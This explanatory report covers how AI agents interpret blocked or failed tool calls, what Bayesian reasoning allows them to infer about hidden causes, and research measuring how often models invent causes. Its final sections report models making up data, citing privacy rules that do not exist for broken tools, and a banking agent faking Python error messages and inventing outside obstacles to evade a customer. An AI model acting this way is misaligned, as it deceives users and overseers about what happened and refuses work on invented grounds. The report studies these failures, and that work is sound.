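# How AI agents explain blocked actions when the cause is hidden from them

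## What does an agent see when its action is blocked?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to complete a task for someone over several steps, such as reading files, querying databases, fetching web pages and running commands. Some of these actions fail because another system blocks them, such as a network filter or a file permission check, and others fail because a server has broken down. The agent then has to tell its user what happened, often with only a few words of error text to go on. If it says that a password has expired, the user will renew the password, and if it says that a company firewall blocked the action, the user will write to the IT department. Either user may waste an afternoon if the agent had no evidence for the cause it named.

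### One request, from the agent to the blocker

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs, and a surrounding program, the *harness*, carries out the call. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software, each tool has a unique name and a machine-readable schema that describes it. The protocol's *Tools* page (2026) lists database queries and computations among the typical uses. The tool returns content, called the *payload*, and usually a status that marks the call as a success or a failure. The agents in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) had a fairly ordinary set of eight tools: reading a file, writing a file, listing a directory, checking that a file exists, running shell commands, querying a database,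 sending web requests and doing arithmetic.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange in notation. A tool τ receives a call c and returns a payload z = τ(c). The model then writes its final answer y = M(q, s, c, z), where q is the user's query and s is the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deployed the agent. These four inputs don't include the internal state of the tool or the state of anything between the agent and the tool, so those states can affect the answer only through z, unless the prompt mentions them. A longer task adds earlier calls and payloads to the inputs, which may help, but each earlier payload also contains only what a tool returned.

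Suppose that a user asks an agent to download a sales table from a public data site and count its rows. The agent calls its download tool, which sends this request:

```
GET /tables/sales.csv HTTP/1.1
Host: data.example.org
```

The user's company routes all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a relay that compares each destination with a list of permitted sites. The data site is not on the list. The proxy stops the request and sends back an answer of its own:

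```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
Content-Length: 0
```

The download tool returns the status code and the empty body to the agent. The data site never received the request, but the agent can't tell this from the response, because the site itself could have sent the same two lines. Under *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard that defines the web's status codes, a 403 means that the server understood the request and refuses to fulfil it. The server may give its reason in the response body but doesn't have to, and a 403 with no explanation is a *bare* 403. Bare 403s occur in real deployments. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents behind a proxy that returned one for every blocked domain, without telling the agents that any restriction existed.

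The blocked download in this example is an *opaque refusal*, a blocked action whose true cause the agent has not been shown and cannot inspect. The agent could read the proxy's list if it had access to the proxy, but the filter would be ineffective if the agent could also edit the list.

Some failures never reach the model. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* distinguishes tool errors, which are marked `isError: true` and reach the model, from protocol errors, which do not. The information an agent gets about a failure therefore depends on the harness as well as on the system that caused the failure.

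### The kinds of blocker

File permissions are the oldest of these barriers. The operating system checks the agent's account against a file's permissions and returns a short error if they do not allow the action. Kaynar and colleagues produced real errors of this type by removing every permission from a file before the agent started. In Davidovich and colleagues' environment, attempts to write to a protected directory failed with EROFS, the system's code for a read-only file system, and privileged operations failed with EPERM, "operation not permitted". These codes are more informative than a bare 403 because they identify the type of limit. They do not show who set it or why, so the agent sees the same error whether an administrator chose the limit deliberately or carelessly left an old setting in place.

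A network filter hides more. The agent in the running example does not learn which sites are on the list, or even that a list exists. If a program tries to bypass the proxy and connect directly, the filter may refuse the connection, just as a machine with no server running would.

An agent with expired credentials usually receives a 401, which means that the request lacked valid proof of identity. The HTTP standard requires the server to include a challenge, a header that specifies how the client should authenticate. This response narrows the possible causes considerably, but the agent still cannot tell whether the key expired, was revoked or was mistyped. The standard also allows a 403 when the server considers the credentials in a request insufficient. If the server treats an expired key this way, the agent receives the same code that the company proxy sends.

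Some harnesses use a permission classifier, a program that checks each proposed action before it runs and decides whether to allow it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when an action is denied in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent receives the reason along with the denial. If a harness returned only the word "denied", the agent would have to guess which rule it had broken, or whether the classifier had misread a harmless command.

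Other blockers act on an agent's tools, but the company that serves the model may also run a safety classifier that acts on requests to the model itself. Davidovich and colleagues met several versions during their tests. OpenAI's serving layer sometimes cut off the model's output with a message that the content had been "flagged for possible cybersecurity risk", which gave a category but did not identify the offending passage. On the Anthropic route, a refusal arrived as the text of an ordinary successful response and ended the run, so the agent had no further turn in which to explain anything. When the classifiers attached to Claude Fable 5 flagged a request, the provider passed it to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agent saw no sign of this, so it could report neither the intervention nor the reason for it.

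Finally, an action can fail because of a malfunction, without anyone having decided to stop it. A server returns a 500 when it hits an unexpected internal condition and a 503 when it is overloaded or under maintenance. Kaynar and colleagues included a 503 among their nine types of fault, along with time-outs, a locked-database error and a script that exits with an error code. The agent learns roughly where the problem is, but not which component failed or how long it will take to repair.

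These categories can produce the same response. In the running example, a bare 403 could come from the company's filter, a data site that reserves the table for paying customers, a site where the agent's key lacks sufficient permission, or a site that refuses everyone by mistake because it is misconfigured.

The same restriction can also produce different messages. Queensland Government's *HTTP status references* assigns 403 to a restricted resource that the user is allowed to know about, and 404, "not found", to one whose existence should stay secret. Fielding and colleagues' HTTP standard also allows this substitution. So even when a message seems to state a cause, it is only evidence about the cause. A 404 can mean that access was refused, and an agent that receives one and reports "the file does not exist" may be repeating a statement that the server's owner meant to mislead.

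### Whether the action failed, and why

Whether a response shows that an action failed and whether it gives a reason are separate questions. Sethi and colleagues define a *signalled failure* as one where the status returned with the content marks the call as failed. In an unsignalled failure, the status still indicates success, but the content is missing, redacted, corrupted or cut short. Of the eight types of failure they test, two are signalled (a server error and a time-out) and six are not. In this report, a *signalled cause* is a reason for the failure that is stated in the response. Failures and causes can each be signalled or unsignalled, which gives four combinations.

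| | Cause signalled | Cause not signalled |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure signalled** | A 403 whose body states that the action needs an administrator's role | A bare 403 |
| **Failure not signalled** | A status of 200 ("OK") with a sign-in page in place of the file, and on it a notice that the session has expired | A status of 200 with an empty list |

MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, gives an example of a response with both signals. A client asks a server to delete a user account. The server recognises the client but returns a 403, with a body that contains the label "InsufficientPermissions" and the sentence "Deleting users requires the 'admin' role." The status code is the same as in the running example, but the body allows an agent that receives this response to pass the reason on and point to where it came from.

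A response can include the reason an action was blocked without signalling that the action failed. This is fairly common on the web, where sites often answer an expired session with a valid sign-in page. The Anthropic refusals described above are similar, since the system returns them as successful responses with the reason in the text. Software that checks only the status will record a success, but a model that reads the content has a good chance of understanding that something went wrong and what it was.

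With neither signal, the agent has to work out the failure for itself. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) used only payloads of this type in its tests. Each had a status of 200 and contained an empty list, a null value, a single record with all its useful fields missing, or the message "errorcode_x74" where the data should have been. The last is a borderline case, because the word "error" hints at a failure even though the status indicates success. A working database also returns an empty list when no record matches, so an agent that receives one cannot tell from the payload alone whether the search failed or found nothing.

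The case that matters most for explanations of blocked actions is one where the agent is told that its action failed but not why. In the running example, the agent knows that the download failed, so it has no excuse for reporting a row count, but it doesn't know the cause. Experiments that return missing or corrupted data with a success status test a related ability, which is noticing that a failure occurred. A model could be excellent at noticing failures and still make up the reasons for them.

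### What the agent can tell the user

After the bare 403, the agent might tell the user that the table has 48,000 rows. That is a *fabricated value*, data the agent presents as a tool's result though the tool did not return it. The agent might instead write, "Your company's firewall is blocking this site." That is an *invented cause*, a reason the agent states as fact though nothing it observed supports it. The statement is true in this example, but it is still an invented cause because the agent had no evidence for it when it wrote the sentence. A user can't tell from the wording whether such a guess is correct.

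In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) give a workable test for whether a claim is supported. For each of 100 tasks, they show the model the user's request and the failed tool's output, but withhold a list of the evidence needed to complete the task legitimately. A claim is unsupported if it depends on listed evidence that is missing from the output. They apply the test to claims that a task succeeded and to concrete details such as values, quotations and counts. The test can easily be extended to claims about causes. To blame "your company's firewall", an agent would need evidence such as a line in the tool's response that identifies the proxy, or an earlier message about the company's network rules.

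Existing labels cover only some invented causes. Sethi and colleagues use "unfaithful refusal" for an answer that withholds the value and blames a policy, permission, safety or capability limit that the evidence does not support. Singh has a similar category for made-up policy, privacy, legal and authorisation reasons. If an agent responded to the bare 403 with "the data site is down", its answer would fit neither category. Under Singh's scheme it would count as honest, because Singh defines an honest answer as one that attributes the missing data to a technical failure. That rule is reasonable for Singh's tests, where the tools really had failed. It does not work when the cause might be a deliberate restriction, because "the site is down" is then as much a guess as "the firewall blocked it".

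A model may also refuse to download the table because it judges the request harmful or improper. In that case it makes no tool call, so no payload comes back and no outside system has blocked anything. This can look identical to a tool failure from the user's side. A model that responds "I cannot access this record for privacy reasons" may be declining the request, or it may be inventing a reason when the database is broken. Singh distinguishes the two by their trigger. An excessive refusal responds to something in the user's prompt, while an invented privacy reason responds to something in the tool's output.

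An *honest report* states that the action failed and claims no more about the cause than the evidence supports. In the running example, the agent could say, "The download failed with a 403 and no explanation, so I don't know whether the site refused it or something on your network did." The report may include a guess if the wording shows how uncertain it is, and a number can show this more precisely than a word like "probably". An agent's numbers have good *calibration* if they match how often the guessed causes turn out to be right. For example, if the agent gives "a network filter" a probability of 70% after each of 100 refused downloads, a filter should have caused about 70 of the refusals.

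## How much can an agent infer about the cause of a refusal?

Bayes' rule is the standard way for an agent to arrive at an estimate such as a 70% probability of a network filter. It combines how common each possible cause is with how well that cause predicts the response the agent received. With plausible numbers, one or two refusals are enough for a fairly confident guess about the broad type of cause. No number of refusals will settle some narrower questions, such as whether anyone meant to block this particular site.

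### Bayes' rule and the refused download

Suppose that an agent considers several possible causes, H₁ to Hₙ, exactly one of which is true, and then observes some evidence E. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each cause in the light of that evidence:

```
P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) / [P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + ... + P(E | Hₙ) × P(Hₙ)]
```

P(Hᵢ) is the *prior*, the probability of the cause before seeing the evidence. P(E | Hᵢ) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if that cause is true. The result, P(Hᵢ | E), is the *posterior*. The denominator is the same for every cause and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

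The agent that was refused the sales table could consider four possible causes: the company allows only listed sites and the data site's domain isn't on the list, the agent's credential for the site has expired, the site's own server is blocking the request, or something else. The numbers in the table are illustrative, not measured. The likelihood is fairly low for an expired credential because that usually produces a 401, and middling for a block by the remote server because many sites explain their refusals.

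| Possible cause | Prior | Likelihood of first bare 403 | Posterior | Likelihood of second bare 403 | New posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain not on the allowed list | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Expired credential | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Block by the remote server | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.45, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.02, which add up to 0.63. Dividing 0.45 by 0.63 gives about 0.71 for the allowed list, a modest gain on the agent's initial 0.50. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) reproduces a widely used scale by Kass and Raftery on which odds below 3 to 1 are "not worth more than a bare mention", and 0.71 corresponds to odds of only 2.5 to 1. An agent that told its user without qualification that the company's filter had blocked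 the site would be wrong almost three times in ten, even if every number in the table were correct.

Later in the same task, the agent needs exchange rates from a second site, which is also missing from the company's list, and gets another bare 403. A company that allows only listed sites would probably refuse this one too. But the expired credential was for the data site, and that site's owner doesn't control the second site, so a second refusal would be a coincidence under either of those explanations. The probability that the allowed list is the cause rises to 0.97. The agent needed the exchange rates anyway, so this request doesn't raise the question of which tests it may run on a barrier.

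The two refusals were identical, but the second gave the agent far more information about the cause. A refusal helps distinguish two causes only to the extent that its likelihood differs between them. The ratio of these likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. The odds that the cause was the allowed list rather than a block by the remote server start at 2.5 to 1. The first refusal multiplies them by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the second by 0.9/0.05, or 18, which brings them to 81 to 1.

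### Causes that no evidence can separate

The user may also want to know whether somebody chose to keep the data site off the list. We assign 0.40 of the 0.50 prior to a default rule, under which the proxy refuses any site that nobody has reviewed, and 0.10 to a deliberate block, where an administrator reviewed this site and rejected it. We assume that the proxy would answer any given request, including this one, with the same messages in both cases.

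After the first refusal, the probability of a default rule is 0.57 and that of a deliberate block is 0.14. After the second, they are 0.78 and 0.19. Both have risen, but the odds between them are still 4 to 1 because each refusal is equally likely under either cause (a Bayes factor of 1). A thousand more refusals would only bring the probabilities close to 0.8 and 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats this as the essence of Bayesian updating: if new evidence cannot distinguish two possibilities, a person who was twice as confident in one of them should remain so.

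Statisticians call the choice between the two rules *non-identifiable*. Sosa and colleagues state the condition formally by dividing the unknowns into θ₁ and θ₂. Here, θ₁ is the broad cause and θ₂ is the type of rule behind it. Given data y, θ₂ is non-identifiable if the likelihood does not depend on it, so that p(y | θ₁, θ₂) = p(y | θ₁). Then p(θ₂ | θ₁, y) = p(θ₂ | θ₁), so once the broad cause is known, the data give no further information about the type of rule.

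They also point out that the overall probability of θ₂ can still change. In the example, the probability of a deliberate block rose from 0.10 to 0.19 only because the filter became more probable. Nothing the agent saw was evidence about anyone's intentions. An agent that watched only this number might tell the user there was growing evidence that somebody had singled out the data site. That explanation would be badly misleading even though the number is right, because the probability of the innocent default rule rose four times as much.

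Engineers who build fault monitors have studied a related limit without using probabilities. They model a machine as a *discrete-event system*, which moves from state to state as events occur. The monitor can observe only some of these events, and it cannot observe the fault itself. According to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), Sampath and colleagues introduced *diagnosability* for these systems in 1995. A system is diagnosable if, after any fault, the monitor can always infer within a bounded delay that a fault has occurred.

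*A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) gives the condition under which an outside observer can't reliably detect a system's faults. For every number of steps Δ, there must be a fault-free run ρ and a faulty run ρ′ that continues for at least Δ steps after the fault, with tr(ρ) = tr(ρ′). Here tr(ρ) is the trace of the run, the part the observer can see. Waiting longer doesn't guarantee an answer in such a system, because however long the observer waits, some faulty run will still look the same as a fault-free one.

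In the download example, the agent already knows that the action failed, so its difficulty is closer to what *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls isolatability, the ability to identify the specific type of fault within a bounded number of events. The default rule and the deliberate block fail this condition because both can produce the same series of 403s at any length. An expired credential and the allowed list also fail it, because a run of refusals from unrelated sites is improbable but still possible after a credential expires, so the agent never reaches certainty. The two pairs differ under Bayes' rule, since each new refusal like the second one multiplies the odds of the list against the credential by 18 but leaves the odds between the two types of rule at 4 to 1.

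This limit applies to an observer in the agent's position, and someone else may see more. Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis developed a version of diagnosability for systems with several observers, called *codiagnosability*. It requires only that at least one observer can reach the correct diagnosis, as *Runtime Verification* explains. The company's network administrator can check the proxy's configuration and the record of reviewed sites, which may quickly reveal a cause that the agent could never infer from refusals.

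The proxy's designers could also remove the limit by having it return one message for unreviewed sites and another for rejected ones. A single refusal could then show the agent which of the two rules applied. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, observe that engineers often design a system's control and diagnosis separately, which can significantly affect what the diagnosis can achieve.

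### A cause that is missing from the list

Bayes' rule assumes that the true cause is among those listed. Suppose the harness has a download quota and returns a bare 403 to every request once the agent has used up the quota. An agent that had considered only the filter, the credential and the remote server would divide all its probability among three false causes. It would end up about 98% sure that the filter was responsible, because the filter best explains refusals from unrelated sites.

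*Inference to the best explanation* is the rule that one should believe whichever available explanation best accounts for the evidence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that this explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot". Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen, argue in their reply, *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, that even if the best explanation of any evidence were always true, people can choose only among the explanations they have thought of. The rule therefore needs a further premise to reach the truth.

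Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and their cheese disappears. The only explanations they consider are an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is almost certainly false because the likely cause, a mouse, isn't among them.

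Peter Lipton, a leading defender of the rule, replied that one can always compare an explanation with its negation, and one of the two must be true. But "it was not a prank" explains neither the scratching nor the missing cheese, so, as Dellsén argues, almost any explanation would beat its negation. Jonah Schupbach instead blamed the list of hypotheses, arguing that even a valid deductive rule can give false conclusions when its premises are false. Dellsén's answer, that the premises in the mouse example are all true, also seems right. The noises did occur and the prank is the best of the three explanations considered, yet the conclusion is still improbable. Whether the fault lies with the rule or the list makes no difference to a user who has received a false diagnosis.

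Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes a version that accepts the best explanation only if it is also good enough in its own right, though there is no agreed standard for "good enough". Another version, from Theo Kuipers, concludes only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its listed rivals. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, doubts that comparing explanations is what justifies believing one. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow the inference only when a person already has certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations.

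Following Davey, an agent could think through the causes that would readily occur to anyone who knows the tools before it names one. It could also draw a comparative conclusion, which is safer than an absolute one. For example, "Two unrelated sites refused me, which fits a network filter better than an expired key" is still fair even if the real cause turns out to be the quota.

The "something else" row in the table is the Bayesian way to allow for an incomplete list. A discussion among statisticians, published in 1962 and reprinted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015), brought out its difficulties. Leonard Savage argued that adding "something else" always completes a list of hypotheses, and that this works well enough as long as one can honestly consider it improbable. George Barnard asked what the probability of heads would be if "something else" were true of a coin, and answered that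 nobody knows. "Something else" has no definite likelihood because it doesn't predict anything.

Barnard's complaint applies to the two likelihoods of 0.20 in the bottom row of the table, which are guesses about an unspecified cause. If they could take any value from 0 to 1, the probability of the allowed list after one refusal would lie between 0.63 and 0.74, so the guesses make little difference. After two refusals, it would lie between 0.79 and 0.98, so the figure of 0.97 depends partly on a number that no evidence supports. A careful agent could say "probably a network filter" instead of giving a probability to two digits.

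Surprising evidence can also suggest a cause that nobody had considered. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes for *Salmonella*. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests come back positive. Even in a careless kitchen, the probability of this is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, but contaminated test strips would make it certain. If the inspector had given contaminated strips a prior probability of only 1% and a careless kitchen 99%, contaminated strips would now be about 32 times as likely as a careless kitchen. Similarly, an agent that receives the same refusal from many sites should consider that its own tools may be at fault.

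To add a cause that comes up later, Wenmackers and Romeijn split the "something else" hypothesis into the new cause and a smaller remainder, and keep the ratios among the old causes the same. Suppose the agent finds a mention of the download quota in its tool's documentation. It could give the quota 0.04 of the 0.10 probability it originally gave "something else", with a likelihood of 1 for both refusals. After the two refusals, the probability of the quota would rise to about 0.09 and that of the allowed list would be 0.89, still 81 times that of a block by the remote server.

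Wenmackers and Romeijn themselves represent the catch-all with sets of probability assignments rather than such precise numbers. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) points out that their method loses the classical guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will eventually match those of the true hypothesis. The paper offers a modified method that keeps a version of the guarantee.

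### Where an agent's priors come from

The worked example rests on the assumption that half of such failures come from the allowed list. Bayes' rule doesn't provide this prior probability, and philosophers disagree about how to choose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free of bias, which many of them take to mean giving each possibility equal probability unless there is a reason not to.

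The subjective rule is too permissive to protect a user, because an agent that starts every task 99% sure that a firewall is the cause would satisfy it. Giving every cause the same starting probability has a different problem, because the results depend on how the agent divides up the causes. If there are four causes at 0.25 each, a bare 403 raises the probability of the allowed list to 0.47. If the agent splits the allowed list into two causes, the default rule and the deliberate block, each of the five causes gets 0.20. The allowed list then starts at 0.40, and the same 403 raises it to 0.64, although nothing about the network has changed.

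According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction, Lipton suggested a third source of priors, in which hypotheses that explain better get higher priors. The entry also cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people grossly overrated simple explanations compared with complicated ones. A record of what has caused refusals on the network would be a much better guide than how neat an explanation sounds.

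Most agents probably don't have such a record. A language model's expectations about a 403 presumably come from its training text and any information about the deployment in the system prompt and earlier payloads. Forum posts and documentation describe the errors that people found worth writing about, so how often an error appears online is a poor guide to how often one company's proxy refuses a download.

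Suppose the illustrative priors suit the company with the proxy, and its agent is then deployed at a small firm with almost no filtering. The correct priors there are 0.02 for an allowed list, 0.50 for an expired credential, 0.40 for a block by the remote server and 0.08 for something else. If the agent keeps its old priors, it will be badly calibrated even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly. After one bare 403, it reports a 71% chance of a filter, when the correct figure is about 5%. After a refusal from a second site, it reports 97%, when the correct figure is about 44%.

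Evidence that strongly favours the true cause will eventually outweigh an agent's mistaken starting odds, but it doesn't correct them. The agent started with odds of 2.5 to 1 for a filter against a block by the remote server, when they should have been 1 to 20. Its odds were 50 times too high, and they still are after both refusals, at 81 to 1 instead of about 1.6 to 1. When causes produce identical messages, more refusals don't help at all, so an agent that wrongly expects default rules to outnumber deliberate blocks by 4 to 1 will go on expecting it. Only information from outside the refusals could reveal the mistake, such as a comparison of the agent's stated probabilities with the causes an administrator later confirmed.

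### When the absence of a reason is evidence

An agent that receives a bare 403 learns that its request was refused and that no explanation was given. The missing explanation helps narrow down the cause only if some possible causes come with an explanation more often than others.

Suppose the agent knows from earlier requests that the data site nearly always explains its refusals, as the server in MDN's example does by naming the role a user lacks. The likelihood of a bare 403, if the remote server is blocking the request, might then fall from 0.50 to 0.05. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability after one refusal is 0.83 for the allowed list and 0.02 for the remote server. If instead the company's proxy normally returns a page citing its policy, an empty body is evidence against the proxy. Cutting the proxy's likelihood from 0.90 to 0.09 leaves the allowed list at 0.20 and makes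 a block by the remote server the most probable cause, at 0.44.

An empty response body is evidence that somebody is hiding something only if deliberate blocks lack an explanation more often than default ones do. In the running example, the proxy treats both the same way, so the empty body is no evidence about anyone's motives. It is also no evidence if the download tool discards every response body before the agent sees it, because the agent then sees a blank whatever the cause.

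The same reasoning applies when the response doesn't show that anything failed. If a database returns an empty list with a success status, the agent must weigh how often a working database finds no match against how often a broken one fails without an error. If the database nearly always reports its faults, "no match" is the better guess, but the agent can know that only if it has some experience of that database. Sethi and colleagues counted both made-up values and made-up reasons for withholding a value as fabrication. They attribute most of the fabrication they found to asking models to infer failures that the input doesn't explicitly report.

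## How often do models invent a cause?

Models do invent causes for failed actions, but the measured rates range from one reply in 396 to half the turns of a single conversation, so the details of each set-up matter more than the headline figures. Most of the direct evidence comes from two experiments from 2026. In one, tools failed without an error message, and in the other, an agent's instructions forbade it to give the true explanation. Related work tests whether a model's diagnosis of a failure depends on whose failure it is. Researchers have measured how often models make up data after a failed action far more thoroughly than how often they make up a reason for the failure.

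### Policy reasons for broken tools

Singh tested four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3) with 12 simulated business tools that looked up things like customer profiles, account balances, contracts and medical records. In each run, a user made one routine request, the model called a tool, the tool returned one of four empty or broken payloads with a success status, and the model replied. Every combination of 30 requests, four payloads and four models was tested, for a total of 480 runs.

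Neither the tool descriptions nor the system prompt mentioned privacy, authorisation or policy, so a model that cited such a rule had made it up. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, sorted the replies into three classes. It labelled replies honest if they admitted a technical failure, fabrications if they presented the useless payload as a real result, and "unfaithful safety refusals" if they blamed a policy, privacy, legal or ethical rule.

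Singh left out 84 runs that ended in errors. The two Llama models accounted for 81 of these, often because they repeatedly called a broken tool until they hit a limit. Of the remaining 396 replies, 224 were fabrications (56.6%), 171 were honest (43.2%) and one was an unfaithful refusal (0.25%). In that refusal, the larger Llama model falsely claimed that the task exceeded the limits of its functions. This was a claim about its abilities, so no model invented a policy or privacy reason under the neutral prompt.

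Singh then repeated the experiment with safety language in the system prompt, telling the models to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information. This time the models gave false reasons in 15 of 380 valid replies (3.95%): six from GPT-4o, four from GPT-4o-mini, three from the larger Llama and two from the smaller. For example, when a user asked for a patient's allergy history, the tool returned nothing usable, but one model replied that it could not access medical records "due to privacy and security protocols".

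Singh describes this as a 15.6-fold increase. That multiple is imprecise because only one case occurred under the neutral prompt, and a second would have halved it. The evidence that false reasons increased at all is stronger. They became more common in all four models, and a standard significance test puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at about 0.0002. However, that test treats every run as independent, and many of the 15 cases came from the same few requests.

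Nine of the 15 cases involved the medical records tool. Only two of the 30 requests used that tool, so it accounted for at most 32 runs under the safety prompt, and at least 28% of those produced a false reason. The other six cases involved contracts, user profiles and staff records. There were none with the financial and stock-keeping tools. The 3.95% average is therefore a poor estimate for most real deployments. A hospital's agent might invent privacy rules far more often, and a warehouse's agent might hardly ever do so.

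The 15 replies may not all have been explanations of a failure. The safety prompt forbade the models to share confidential information, and a medical record is an obvious example. Singh answers that no policy in the system restricted these particular records, so the models made up the claim that the rule covered them. But a model with this prompt might also have withheld a record that the tool had successfully returned, in which case it would have been declining the request rather than inventing a cause for a broken tool. Runs with working tools could have distinguished the two cases, but Singh's design did not include any. Some replies do look like claims about the data, such as one saying that a contract's termination clause "is not available due to privacy and data security concerns".

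### What Singh's labels leave out

The 56.6% fabrication rate is probably too high. Singh's rules count it as fabrication when a model receives an empty list and replies "no transactions found", because the experimenter knows that the tool was broken. The model cannot tell that from an empty list, so its reply may be a reasonable reading of the evidence.

At most 120 of the 396 valid runs used the empty list. Even if Gemini had labelled all of those replies fabrications and all should have counted as honest, the fabrication rate would fall only to about 26%. Labels for some other payloads are also doubtful. After a null value, one model said there was "no profile data available" for a user, which was counted as a fabrication. Another said it was "unable to retrieve the profile" and that the data might not be available or the user ID might be wrong, which was counted as honest. The second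 reply is better because it leaves the cause open, but the two differ much less than an honest reply differs from one that makes up an account balance.

The honest class is a bigger problem for counting invented causes, because a reply that guesses at a technical fault can still be classed as honest. The instructions to Gemini give "the system returned an error" as an example of an honest reply. Singh's experiment can therefore show how often models invent rules, but the 171 honest replies may include an unknown number of invented technical causes. The 0.25% figure is best read as a minimum for all invented causes.

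Gemini labeled 16 refusals as unfaithful across both conditions, and a human annotator who could not see its labels agreed on 15 of them, so the cases Singh did count are mostly sound. Sethi and colleagues found a similarly low rate of false reasons, from 0 to 1.74% depending on the prompt.

Singh also proposes a simple detector for live systems, which flags a reply if the payload was empty or malformed and the reply contains a term such as "privacy", "restricted" or "not authorized". On the 396 neutral-prompt replies, it raised no false alarms but missed the only unfaithful refusal, which blamed the model's functions and used none of the listed terms. One case is too few to estimate how many invented rules the detector would catch in practice, and it would not catch an invented server fault.

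### A banking agent with no honest way out

A much higher rate comes from an experiment that put an agent under heavy pressure to explain itself. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) studied what they call *constraint-evasive fabrication*, in which an agent presents a made-up outside obstacle as fact when no reply can satisfy all of its conflicting instructions.

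Rodríguez and colleagues became interested in this behavior after an uncontrolled test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. A user who had already tried several ways around the identity check told the agent that "the LLM connection will die" unless it gave up the billing information. The agent's next three replies looked like Python error messages, complete with memory addresses. When the user offered to continue with the identity check, the agent went back to normal. Rodríguez and colleagues compare the agent's behavior to an animal playing dead.

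The story is striking, but it is weak evidence. The messages have the same format as real errors from a popular Python library for retrying failed calls, so the software around the model could conceivably have produced them. But Rodríguez and colleagues report that no such errors existed anywhere in the system, and the memory addresses as printed contain the letter "w", which real addresses never do. The behaviour never recurred in their controlled experiments.

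In those experiments, the GPT-4o agent played a bank employee. Fixed rules determined which steps it could take after each step, and the experimenters deleted the step that let it view a customer's bill. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer who kept asking for the bill. The experimenters then added instructions to the agent's prompt one level at a time, and most of the later additions ruled out a way of answering honestly.

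| Level | What the prompt added | Turns with an invented obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | At first nothing, then a threat of replacement, permission to give plausible explanations, and hints at invented obstacles | 0 of 360 |
| 4 | A compliance display with alerts for violations, to stop the agent from leaking data | 0 of 60 |
| 5 | Removal of all billing data, and checks that the agent stayed in its role | 8 of 60, then 14 of 240 in longer sessions |
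| 6 | A statement that the agent was unfamiliar with the bank's policies | 4 of 30 |
| 7 | A ban on retracting earlier claims, with sample excuses and fragments of error messages | 29 of 60, then 71 of 240 in longer sessions |

The inventions could be elaborate. In one session at level 5, the prompt described only a customer records screen that was still loading. At turn 12, the agent told the customer that an "audit restriction" on the billing module was blocking the details. When the customer questioned this, the agent instead blamed a delayed hand-off between the main records system and the billing module.

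The longer sessions in the table were eight conversations of 60 turns each, four at level 5 and four at level 7. The agent invented an obstacle in six of the eight, and the number of turns affected in those six ranged from one to 30. Level 7 produced about five times as many such turns as level 5. (Rodríguez and colleagues give a ratio of 3.8, but their average for level 7 includes a session with no inventions, while their average for level 5 excludes such a session.) The inventions also started earlier at level 7, at turn 15 on average, compared with turn 28 at level 5.

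It is hard to fully accept Rodríguez and colleagues' description of the behaviour as spontaneous, because an agent that makes up a time-out at the higher levels is partly following instructions. The levels are cumulative. By level 5, the agent's prompt already included permission to offer plausible explanations and a hint about inventing obstacles, and at level 7 it also included sample excuses.

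Encouragement alone was not enough to make the agent invent obstacles. The permission and the hints were in place by level 3, but the agent invented none in the 360 turns up to that point. Instead, it leaked data from its prompt 62 times and dropped its role 26 times. It began to invent obstacles only after Rodríguez and colleagues closed off other ways to answer. They did not run level 5 without the earlier additions, so the experiment cannot show whether closing off those other ways would have been enough without the encouragement.

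Even the strictest prompts did not force the agent to make things up. In the longer sessions, it invented nothing in 169 of the 240 turns, including every turn of one session, although Rodríguez and colleagues argue that fabrication was the only response that met every constraint at level 7.

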